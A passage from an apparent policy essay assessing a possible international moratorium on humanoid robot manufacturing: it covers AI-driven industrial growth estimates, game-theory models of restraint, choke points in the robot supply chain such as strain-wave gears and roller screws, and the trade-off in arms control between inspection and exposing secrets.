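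Davidson and Hadshar's estimates for the start of the second stage matter more for a treaty. They base one on a comparison of a factory's yearly output with the capital it uses. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce output worth as much as that capital. They think AI management could make this two to four times faster, and they settle on an estimate of a year or less.

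The obvious weakness of this calculation is that most factories don't make goods that can be used to build more factories. The $2.6 trillion includes biscuits, for example. The calculation also leaves out the capital of the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturing depends on.

Davidson and Hadshar also ask how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. In their example, a robot replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year. It works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They then lengthen this to one or two years, because fast growth would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. Accounting for cheap AI labour, they shorten it again to about a year. They give this method less weight, and rightly, since it relies on the same optimistic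 assumptions about speed and supervision as Binder's six-week payback.

Davidson and Hadshar are inconsistent about how long the first doublings in the number of robots would take, saying about a year in one place and a few years in another. The most recent doubling took six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that annual robot production, as opposed to the total number of robots, doubles about every three years on average.

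### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) deals with the biscuit problem by tracking what each industry buys from every other, using the US government's input-output tables, which cover about 400 industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a few percentage points.

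For example, a made-up economy with one industry makes $100 of goods a year with $100 of buildings and machines. It uses $50 of the goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining $40 goes into new capacity, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. Its doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.7 years.

With hundreds of industries, the same accounting becomes

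x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, Ax is the material they use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and B records the capital each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output. The growth rate is g. Binder looks for the mix of industries that can sustain the highest g, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. The mix looks very different from today's economy, with about sixteen times the present share of machinery and four times the share of construction.

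Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs one by one, so each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it. The growth rates are converted into doubling times.

| Costs included | Doubling time at current operating hours | Doubling time with round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
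| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. Even if robots and computing needs both cost ten times as much, the economy in the second row still doubles in 2.1 years at current operating hours. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix. A moratorium would hold back the rest of the economy by stopping this very small industry, but a state that wanted to restart it would need only a small part of its resources.

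These figures describe an economy that has already reorganised itself. Binder expects that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also expects that robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes no new technology, but a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets companies change their production methods, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

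The most important objection is that Binder calculates what would happen after full automation without trying to show that full automation is coming. Somebody who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, so a finance minister reading the table in 2026 should discount it heavily.

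Other critics expect one slow industry to hold back the rest. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) found evidence of this in American data, where uneven innovation among an industry's suppliers slowed its productivity. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't examined them in detail and that his tables could obscure the problem by including chips in a larger category. He considers energy the tightest constraint with current technology. He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty because robots couldn't, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people who lose other jobs, such as accountants, can quickly learn the remaining tasks.

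The remaining objection is about demand. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spend all their income on more capital, production outruns consumption and profits collapse. The essay addresses older models of GDP, whereas Binder measures physical output, but someone still has to want that output. When one reader of his series asked who would be buying a car every other day, another answered that states could have arms races, which have no natural limit. If arms races supply the demand, the fastest estimates partly assume the rivalry that a moratorium is supposed to restrain. Binder finds that an economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

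### Two games

Given these growth estimates, a state might fear being the only one to stop. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

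In a simple game theory model, two states each choose to build or hold back. Building brings a state ordinary economic benefits worth 2. If only one state builds, it also gains a lasting advantage worth 4, and the other loses 4 by falling behind. Building also creates a danger that harms both states equally, such as AI systems that nobody can control. Each state loses 3 from this danger if one builds and 4 if both do. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

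If only one state builds, it gets 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 and the other gets −4 − 3 = −7. If both build, each gets 2 − 4 = −2. Each cell of the table lists state A's result first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, −7 | −2, −2 |

A and B each do better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise not to build means little because each side wants to break it even if the other keeps its own.

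Now suppose both governments believe the danger is much greater, with a harm to each of 8 if one state builds and 10 if both do. Everything else stays the same.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −12, −2 |
| **A builds** | −2, −12 | −8, −8 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain too, because building alone gives it −2, while restraining gives it 0. If B builds, A still prefers to build. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will do the same. Reliable verification could give A that confidence, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would only confirm that both sides had a reason to cheat.

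The situation becomes an assurance game when the danger from a single builder exceeds the economic benefit and the lasting advantage combined, which total 6 in this example. This can happen because a state fears the robots more or because it expects less from building first. If the danger stayed at 3 but the advantage from building first were worth only 0.5, because rivals could soon catch up, the result would again be an assurance game.

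For two rival governments to both hold back, the danger has to threaten the builder as well as its rival. A government that is afraid of AI systems escaping control has a reason not to build robots, but one that fears only a rival's robot army has a reason to build more. Both governments also need to see the danger in much the same way. A may think that each would rather hold back as long as the other does, which is an assurance game. If B would in fact rather build whatever A does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, B will build, and A will build in response.

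Binder thinks restraint would fail. He argues that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from acquiring robots and the AI to run them. Any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. He made the same argument about competition in an interview with Forethought.

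Binder's argument is strong if the profits are as large as he calculates and the danger is small. But he leaves the shared danger out of the comparison, which amounts to assuming the prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who thought the first country to automate might lose control of its machines wouldn't see that country as the winner. The profits are also doubtful for now, as the record at BMW and Tesla suggests, so a state that stopped in 2026 would give up less than his figures imply. That makes a moratorium cheaper to agree to early, but the temptation to leave would grow each time the robots improved.

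China and the United States currently act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. China subsidises production, the United States protects its own makers, and neither has described civilian robots as a shared danger. A halt would mostly affect Chinese factories and spare American AI software, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return for agreeing to it.

Two sides that deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating by resuming production. This works as long as the cheater can't build a decisive lead before the other side responds. A temporary moratorium could also be enough. The naval powers held off most battleship building from 1922 until their treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. A robot moratorium of that length would cover the ten years in which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not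 to arrive.

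## How robots are made and where production could be stopped

A state that joined a moratorium could order the companies that assemble robots to stop, or it could cut off a part they can't do without. Cutting off a part works best at a choke point, a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the output. Robot makers must also be unable to switch to a different part, and the control shouldn't shut down every car plant that uses the same one.

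### From rare earths to a finished robot

Actuators are the largest part of the cost of a humanoid robot. Each one combines the motor, gearing and sensors that move a joint. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60% of the cost of a robot's parts. Cameras and other sensors account for 10 to 20%, computers for 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10% each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands.

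The motors contain permanent magnets, usually made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, that let a small, light motor produce a lot of force. After miners dig up the ore, chemical plants separate the rare-earth elements from one another. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal, grind the alloy to powder, and press and bake it into sintered magnets. In 2024 China did 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining, and made 94% of the sintered magnets, according to *Rare earth elements*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Two state-owned groups hold all of China's rare-earth mining quotas.

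A joint has to turn more slowly and with more force than a motor does, so the actuator needs a gear. Many humanoids use strain-wave gears, also called harmonic drives. A flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside sits inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses its teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. The gear is strong, precise and small enough for an elbow, but the maker has to cut the teeth very accurately.

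Other joints, often in the legs, use an actuator in which a screw turns the motor's rotation into a straight-line push. In a planetary roller screw, small threaded rollers between the shaft and the nut spread the load over many points of contact, so the screw can carry more than an ordinary one of the same size. Roller screws are the most expensive component in a humanoid, at about 20% of the cost of its parts, according to Humanoid.guide (2026), a site that tracks the industry.

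Each joint also has bearings and an encoder, a sensor that measures its angle. Six-axis force sensors, usually at the wrist or ankle, measure pushes and twists in every direction. Assemblers then bolt the joints to the frame, connect the wiring and calibrate the robot so that its software has the exact position of every joint and camera. According to McKinsey, the software has to coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often at least a thousand times a second.

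The table below sets out each stage. The country shares for magnets come from the IEA, and those for bearings and encoders from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*.

| Stage | Serious suppliers | Main countries | Other users | How hard to replace | Choke point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | Two groups hold China's mining quotas; many magnet makers | China 94%, Japan about 5% (sintered) | Electric cars, wind turbines, drones | Hard without making joints heavier | **Partly**: supply is concentrated, but robots need little |
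| Motors | Many | China and most industrial countries | Cars, appliances, drones | Easy | No |
| Strain-wave gears | Ten firms have about 90% of revenue | Japan, China, Germany | Factory robots, machine tools | Moderate; other gears work less smoothly | **Yes, for a few years** |
| Roller screws | Three leading brands with two owners | Switzerland, Sweden, Germany | Aircraft, machine tools | Moderate; makers can design joints without them | **Yes, for a few years** |
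| Precision bearings | Many | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Cars, machine tools | Easy | No |
| Encoders | Many | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Factory automation, aircraft | Fairly easy | No |
| Six-axis force sensors | A few specialists | United States, Denmark | Factory robots, laboratories | Moderate; software can estimate force from motor current | Weak |
| Hands | Robot makers themselves and many start-ups | China, United States | Prosthetics, research | Moderate; a simple gripper does some jobs | No |
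| Batteries | At least five very large firms | China, South Korea, Japan | Cars, phones, power tools | Easy | No |
| Onboard computers | Nvidia leads; Qualcomm and Tesla have alternatives | United States for design, Taiwan for the most advanced chips | Cars, drones, cameras | Moderate; older chips or a remote computer can do part of the work | **Partly**, at the chip factories |
| Assembly and calibration | Over 150 firms in China, but a few dominate | China | Electronics and car plants could do the work | Easy, given the parts | **Only while so few firms dominate** |

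Some of these entries are uncertain. Interesting Engineering gives Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan 80 to 85% of the strain-wave market and its Chinese rival Leaderdrive about 10%. According to QYResearch, the ten largest makers together had about 90% of revenue in 2025. Together, these figures would leave little or nothing for the other eight makers in the top ten. Harmonic Drive's share may be out of date, because Leaderdrive's revenue grew by 47% in 2025 and the company is investing in capacity to make another million gears a year.

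The best evidence on roller screws comes from KGG (2025), a company that sells them. KGG says that the leading makers, including GSA, Rollvis and Ewellix, hold more than 70% of the market and that China imports about 80% of the roller screws it uses. GSA bought Rollvis in 2016, and the German company Schaeffler bought Ewellix in 2022.

### How long the choke points will last

Car-parts companies are already moving into both gears and screws. Schaeffler has finished testing a strain-wave gear for humanoids and plans to mass-produce it from 2027 (The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027*, 2026). The company will press the gears into shape instead of cutting away metal, and production will start in Germany before expanding to other regions (Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*). In October 2024 Shanghai Beite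 Technology, which had specialised in car parts, announced a $260 million factory for roller screws (Holistic News' *The Great Game for a Small Screw*).

A new manufacturer can buy complete production lines for strain-wave gears and roller screws from the machine-tool maker EMAG instead of developing the process itself. The lines integrate turning, grinding, gear cutting and inspection. Grinding machines are still scarce. Humanoid.guide expects thread grinding to limit output through 2027 or 2028, so a treaty that relied on controlling these gears and screws would probably become much less effective by about 2030.

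Robot makers can also design around the scarce parts, for example by replacing strain-wave gears with planetary gears, in which several small gears circle a central one. TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* notes that planetary gears come from a more fragmented group of suppliers. Interesting Engineering describes them as stiffer than strain-wave gears and able to carry more load, but less smooth when something pushes back on the joint.

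Prices suggest that some makers have already made this choice. Unitree sells its R1 humanoid for $5,900 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*). A typical humanoid has 14 or 15 strain-wave gears. At the 2024 average price of $234, fourteen would cost almost $3,300, more than half the R1's price, so the R1 probably has few or none.

Cutting off the supply of roller screws would hold back robots that lift heavy loads, but it would have little effect on the small, cheap models that make up much of today's output. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* estimates that manufacturers had capacity for about 19,000 humanoid roller screws in 2025 and made about 15,700, roughly one for each humanoid shipped that year. A robot with roller screws in its legs needs several, so most humanoids must have had none.

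Force sensors are scarce because workers have to calibrate each one carefully, with little automation, and because neither cars nor phones create much demand for them. But a robot can instead estimate forces from the current its motors draw, which is less accurate but needs no extra part. Linear guides, the rails along which some moving parts slide, are less of a problem. McKinsey finds that Bosch Rexroth, Hiwin and THK have enough total capacity, although few of their products are compact and durable enough for humanoids.

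McKinsey also found no independent supplier of complete actuators comparable to an engine supplier in other industries. Most robot makers design their own actuators or develop them with a partner, and Unitree makes its core components itself. A company that makes its own components buys mostly magnets, wire, bearings and metal, which thousands of other factories also buy. Controls on finished actuators would therefore miss some of the largest producers unless inspectors could enter robot makers' workshops.

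### What a million robots a year would need

One million robots a year is about seventeen times the 60,000 that Smart Analytics Global forecast for 2026. At that rate, manufacturers would produce the millions of robot bodies in Cotra's estimate within a few years.

Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* reports that each robot contains an estimated 2 to 4 kg of magnets. Adamas Intelligence estimates that 10,000 robots with 30 to 40 moving joints use just over 30 tonnes, or about 3 kg each. Separately, its *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* reports that the average humanoid has 30 to 40 motors and forecasts a rise towards 78, roughly the number of joints in a human body.

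World magnet output is less certain. MarketPublishers' *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036* puts annual demand near 385,000 tonnes. Adamas Intelligence once calculated that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's yearly output of neodymium magnets. At that rate, one million robots would use about 1.9% of a year's output, or 0.8% if the higher MarketPublishers figure is used for world output.

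MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026* estimates that the world made about 2 million strain-wave gears in 2024. The calculation assumes 14 of these gears per robot, although Interesting Engineering also gives a range of 20 to 40 for a full-size humanoid. The assumption of four roller screws per robot is a guess. The battery figure is based on the 0.75 kWh pack in 1X's home robot and 50 kWh for an average electric car.

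| Input | Per robot | One million robots | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 3 kg | 3,000 tonnes | 0.8 to 1.9% of world output |
| Strain-wave gears | 14 | 14 million | 7 times world output in 2024 |
| Roller screws | 4 | 4 million | about 250 times the number made for humanoids in 2025 |
| Battery cells | 0.75 kWh | 0.75 GWh | about 0.1% of the cells in electric cars sold in 2024 |

Robot makers' demand for magnets would be hard to distinguish from other manufacturers' demand. An electric car's motor needs 2 to 4 kg of magnets, about the same as a robot, and more than 17 million electric cars were sold in 2024. A million robots would need about 3,000 tonnes, which by the IEA's conversions is also about what goes into half a million industrial motors or 80,000 surveillance drones. China has logged flows of rare-earth products in a state database since 2025, but a record that a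 motor factory bought magnets wouldn't show whether its motors ended up in cars or robots.

A million humanoids would use about 14 million strain-wave gears. The more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 would have needed only about 3.6 million, even if each had six. Machine tools and other equipment use some too, but nobody could hide an extra 14 million gears in a market of 2 million, and somebody would first have to build the factories to make them.

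Smaller violations would be much harder to detect. Ten thousand secret humanoids would need 140,000 strain-wave gears, or 7% of world output in 2024, which could easily go unnoticed in a growing market. Leaderdrive's planned expansion alone would provide enough gears for about 70,000 robots a year. A violator could also avoid the strain-wave market entirely by using planetary gears, though the robots would be clumsier.

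The comparison also depends on when a moratorium starts. Yicai's *Concerns About Overcapacity in Robot Industry Are Premature, Industry Insiders Say* reported that Goldman Sachs based its warning about overcapacity on a survey of nine Chinese suppliers, which were planning capacity for 100,000 to 1 million robots a year. If they build those plants before a halt, the parts for a million robots will no longer exceed world capacity. The treaty would then have to close or limit existing factories, and their owners would ask for compensation.

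### Car plants, contract manufacturers and workshops

Final assembly is the easiest stage to move. The contract manufacturer Jabil already builds Apptronik's Apollo humanoids. According to Interesting Engineering, Foxconn and Luxshare, which assemble phones and other electronics, could convert some of their lines to robots at modest extra cost. A car plant also has plenty of room for robot assembly. One million 70 kg robots would weigh 70,000 tonnes, less than a fifth of the yearly output by weight of a plant that makes 250,000 cars a year.

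Tesla's experience shows that a robot maker needs a supply of parts as well as a suitable building. The company is putting its Optimus robot lines in the Fremont, California, hall where it used to make the Model S and Model X. Elon Musk blames the slow start on the parts. He told investors in July 2026 that everything on the robot was new and that "there is no existing supply chain". He had already missed his own forecasts, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty, but McKinsey's account of the parts market supports his claim.

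Others have moved faster. AGIBOT's total output rose from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in about three months. Its founder, Peng Zhihui, found no mature suppliers when the company started, so it developed parts with partners and required key suppliers to respond to problems within half an hour. McKinsey also describes a large car-parts company that went from having no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in less than two years.

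Kokotajlo's forecast that car factories could build a robot economy within months therefore looks too fast for any country that still lacks the gears and actuators. It is more plausible for a country that keeps its suppliers running during a moratorium, for example by making parts for legal industrial robot arms. Even under wartime pressure, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, reached about one aircraft an hour only in 1944. AI systems might shorten the engineering work, but companies would still have to make and install the grinding machines.

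A person with a few thousand dollars can build a humanoid from a published design. ToddlerBot's designers strictly required that one person be able to build the robot at home without special equipment (*ToddlerBot*, 2025). *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a robot that costs less than $5,000 and uses plastic parts from an ordinary 3D printer. Its designers chose components sold in several countries to avoid geographic restrictions, and a cycloidal gearbox because it works better with weak and uneven printed plastic.

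*Arcadian* (2026) presents a sturdier robot that is 1.11 metres tall and costs about $6,800. A workshop cuts the load-bearing parts from metal with a water jet and 3D-prints the rest. The design needs no custom circuit boards or actuators, and its makers publish the drawings, parts list and control software. The robot in *AGILOped* (2025) costs $6,380 and has 12 joints, compared with 30 to 40 in an average humanoid.

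No export control or factory inspection would stop people from building these robots, but a moratorium on mass manufacturing wouldn't need to stop them. The robots are research machines, and none of the designs is presented as able to work daily for years. A workshop that finished two a week would make about 100 a year, so making a million a year would take 10,000 such workshops. Those workshops would also need about 30 million motors. They would have to buy them, because the published designs let a workshop assemble the robots but rely on large factories to make the motors, chips and batteries.

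A government that wanted to cheat could still spread assembly over hundreds of ordinary-looking sites and supply them centrally. Assembly takes little specialised equipment, and the motors could come from plants that also serve car makers. Quality would be harder to control, because each site would have to find and fix faults itself. McKinsey describes parts that work well enough in other products but need further testing and adaptation before a humanoid can balance with them. This duplicated work favours a few larger plants once output reaches hundreds of thousands a year, though it doesn't rule out a hidden programme that makes a few thousand.

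### Could a halt start with China alone?

A halt looks easy to start because production is now concentrated in China. TrendForce expected China to have only about 70% of world production in 2026, while Smart Analytics Global's figure was 97%. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with how few robots American makers have shipped. On either figure, Beijing could stop most of the world's humanoid production on its own. An order to AGIBOT and Unitree would have covered 55% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

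That share is falling fast. Liao estimated that AGIBOT and Unitree accounted for more than 70% of world volume in 2025, and Counterpoint estimated about the same share for the first half of 2026. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) projected nearly 80% for the two companies. The third-quarter figure suggests that smaller makers caught up sooner than TrendForce expected, so a government must control a growing number of companies. Production could become more concentrated again if Unitree completes its planned capacity of 75,000 humanoids a year, which is more than Smart Analytics Global forecast for the whole world in 2026.

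If China stopped, producers elsewhere would try to fill the gap. 1X opened a factory in May 2026 designed for about 10,000 robots a year, though nobody has independently verified how many it has delivered. Hyundai plans to be able to make 30,000 a year by 2028. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Korean supply chains could support around 74,000 humanoids by 2030 and 412,000 by 2035, figures that may include some of Hyundai's robots. The industry often misses its targets, and the Korean government aims for only 1,000 a year by 2029.

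Chinese companies could fill part of the gap from abroad. Most of the suppliers in Goldman Sachs's survey were planning overseas plants, mainly in Thailand, followed by Mexico, according to Futu. A Chinese ban that applied only within China would encourage them to build those plants sooner. To prevent this, Beijing would have to forbid its companies to produce anywhere and stop them from selling their designs and machinery to others.

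A halt in China would slow the replacements more if it also cut off parts. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) points out that robots assembled in the United States still get most of their motors, sensors and wiring from abroad. China's position is strongest in magnets, but losing them would not hold its rivals back for long, as long as governments gave robots priority over cars. A million robots need at most about 2% of the world's magnet output, and Japan alone makes around 5% of sintered magnets. There would also be enough refined rare earths. Magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so a million robots need roughly 900 tonnes, and refineries outside China produce about 8,000.

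That supply should grow. Planned plants outside China could make magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths by 2035, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. That would be enough for some 20 million robots, though well short of what carmakers and others outside China will want. Dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, are scarcer, and China and Myanmar mine about 83% of the supply. Robot makers could use magnets with less of these two elements, or motors without rare earths, if they accept heavier joints.

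China's rivals are in a stronger position on gears and screws, since Japan, Germany and Switzerland have leading makers. South Korea and Japan can supply batteries. Without China, other countries would mainly lack experience in assembling robots cheaply and the dense network of nearby suppliers that makes this possible. If Goldman Sachs's forecast is right, Korean supply chains alone could support more humanoids in 2030 than Smart Analytics Global forecast for the whole world in 2026. A halt could begin with China, but to last beyond about 2030 it would also need South Korea, the United States and Japan, and probably Germany and Switzerland for as long as their gears and screws remain hard to replace.

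## Why inspection exposes secrets as well as cheating

If China, the United States, South Korea and Japan all agreed to stop making robots, each would want to know that the others had stopped. They could let foreign inspectors into their factories, but the inspectors would also see what else a plant made, how it made it and for whom, and a rival could use that knowledge. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

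The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why so many states refuse.

### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B are in dispute over something, such as territory, and B may arm itself. In each period, A either acts against B or offers a way to divide what is in dispute. Acting can mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or building up A's own arms. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to spend money on arming. If B's arming succeeds in that period, A finds out at once. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt.

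Without a deal, B arms because being stronger gets it better offers. A either puts up with this or responds, and both sides waste resources. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, A stops making those offers.

A deal without inspectors can work if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
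| δ | How much a state values the next period's benefits compared with this period's | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | to be found |
| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 1 |
| k | What one period of arming costs B | 0.05 |
| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed | – |
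| V | What B can expect if A catches and punishes it | – |
| W − V | B's gain from arming successfully | 4, 8 or 12 |

The left side is what B risks by cheating. A can reward B with at most S for keeping the deal, because any larger reward would leave A better off with no deal. B loses the reward if its arming succeeds, since A then finds out, or if the arming fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from cheating, minus the cost.

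With these values, the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. If the gain from arming is 4, the right side is 0.33, so A needs at least a 27% chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period. If the gain is 8, the right side is 0.71 and A needs about 72%. If the gain is above about 10.5, no detection rate is enough, because even perfect detection raises the left side only to 0.95. At a gain of 12, for example, the right side is 1.09.

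The last result seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which concludes that good enough monitoring can support a deal however great the temptation, as long as the monitoring reveals nothing else of military value. The results differ because the proofs in the paper's appendix assume periods so short that arming has little chance of succeeding before A can react. A watcher that can react faster can accept less reliable detection. If each period were half as long, λ and k would be about half as large, and a detection chance of roughly 55% would support a deal even with a gain of 12.

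For robots, λ is probably small. A state would need a very large fleet to gain a lasting advantage, and it would first have to build plants for gears and other parts. W − V could be very large if Binder's growth rates are right. It would be much smaller in an assurance game, where even weak monitoring might be enough.

### What changes when inspectors arrive

If A's satellites and spies can't detect enough, B can admit inspectors. That raises τ, but what the inspectors learn may also help A in a war or an arms race. A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet a security condition as well:

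1 + δP − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

P is what A could expect from attacking B or out-arming it after inspectors had been in the country. V is now what B can expect after it expels them and the deal ends. The 1 is the value of the current period, and 1/(1−δ) is the value of all periods together, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The condition requires this total to be large enough to give A more than it would get from exploiting what it has learned, and B more than it would get from expelling the inspectors and arming.

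Suppose that without a deal A would get 14 and B would get 5, which leaves the saving of 1 used above. Once armed, B could expect 13, a gain of 8. Expelling the inspectors and starting to arm is then worth about 5.46 to B from the next period on. The condition holds only if P is no higher than about 14.25, so inspections can improve A's prospects by at most about 0.25, a quarter of what the deal saves. If inspections would help A more than that, B has good reason to keep the inspectors out.

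A workable deal needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it sees than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman expect this when states can make the banned item quickly, at many sites, or in places that hold other secrets. They use nuclear weapons as an example. Producing the material for them takes a few large plants, but a state could turn that material into bombs in small workshops on military bases, so banning the second step would need far more intrusive inspections. Robot production includes both kinds of activity, since there are fairly few gear factories but final assembly can move almost anywhere.

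### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war. It concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so the United States had little reason to rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the inspectors.

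Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting his own life and his regime. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

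The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence of why Iraq refused. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That claim is much harder to establish, because it depends on whether Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about his weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could watch without inspectors, but they reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Governments worried that civilian aircraft could become bombers and that aircraft factories could switch to military work. Inspection could have dealt with these worries. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted the system had worked.

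France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain would not accept them on its own territory because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and British ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

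The superpowers understood the problem from the start of the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. When talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, American negotiators had publicly called for inspections that officials at home doubted the United States could accept. The SALT I agreement of 1972 needed no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites that had become available by then. Satellite images made it possible to count missile launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

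The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could easily miss these missiles because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it later decided that it could not accept them itself. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from the outside. American officials devised a sensor that could identify an SS-20 leaving the plant without revealing the technical details of the SS-25. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

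A robot treaty would face the same problem as with the SS-20 wherever one plant made both humanoids and legal machines. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent because negotiators changed the method of inspection rather than giving up on it. But robots could be harder to inspect than missiles, because a missile factory makes a small number of very large objects, while a robot factory could ship hundreds of machines a day, some of them in pieces.

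The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That total includes everything the states in those races spent, for any reason, so it does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused.

### Which technologies are hardest to control

Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on how a technology's civilian uses affect the trade-off. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay about AI treaties, uses their comparison of missiles and biological weapons. A missile silo is large, immobile and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

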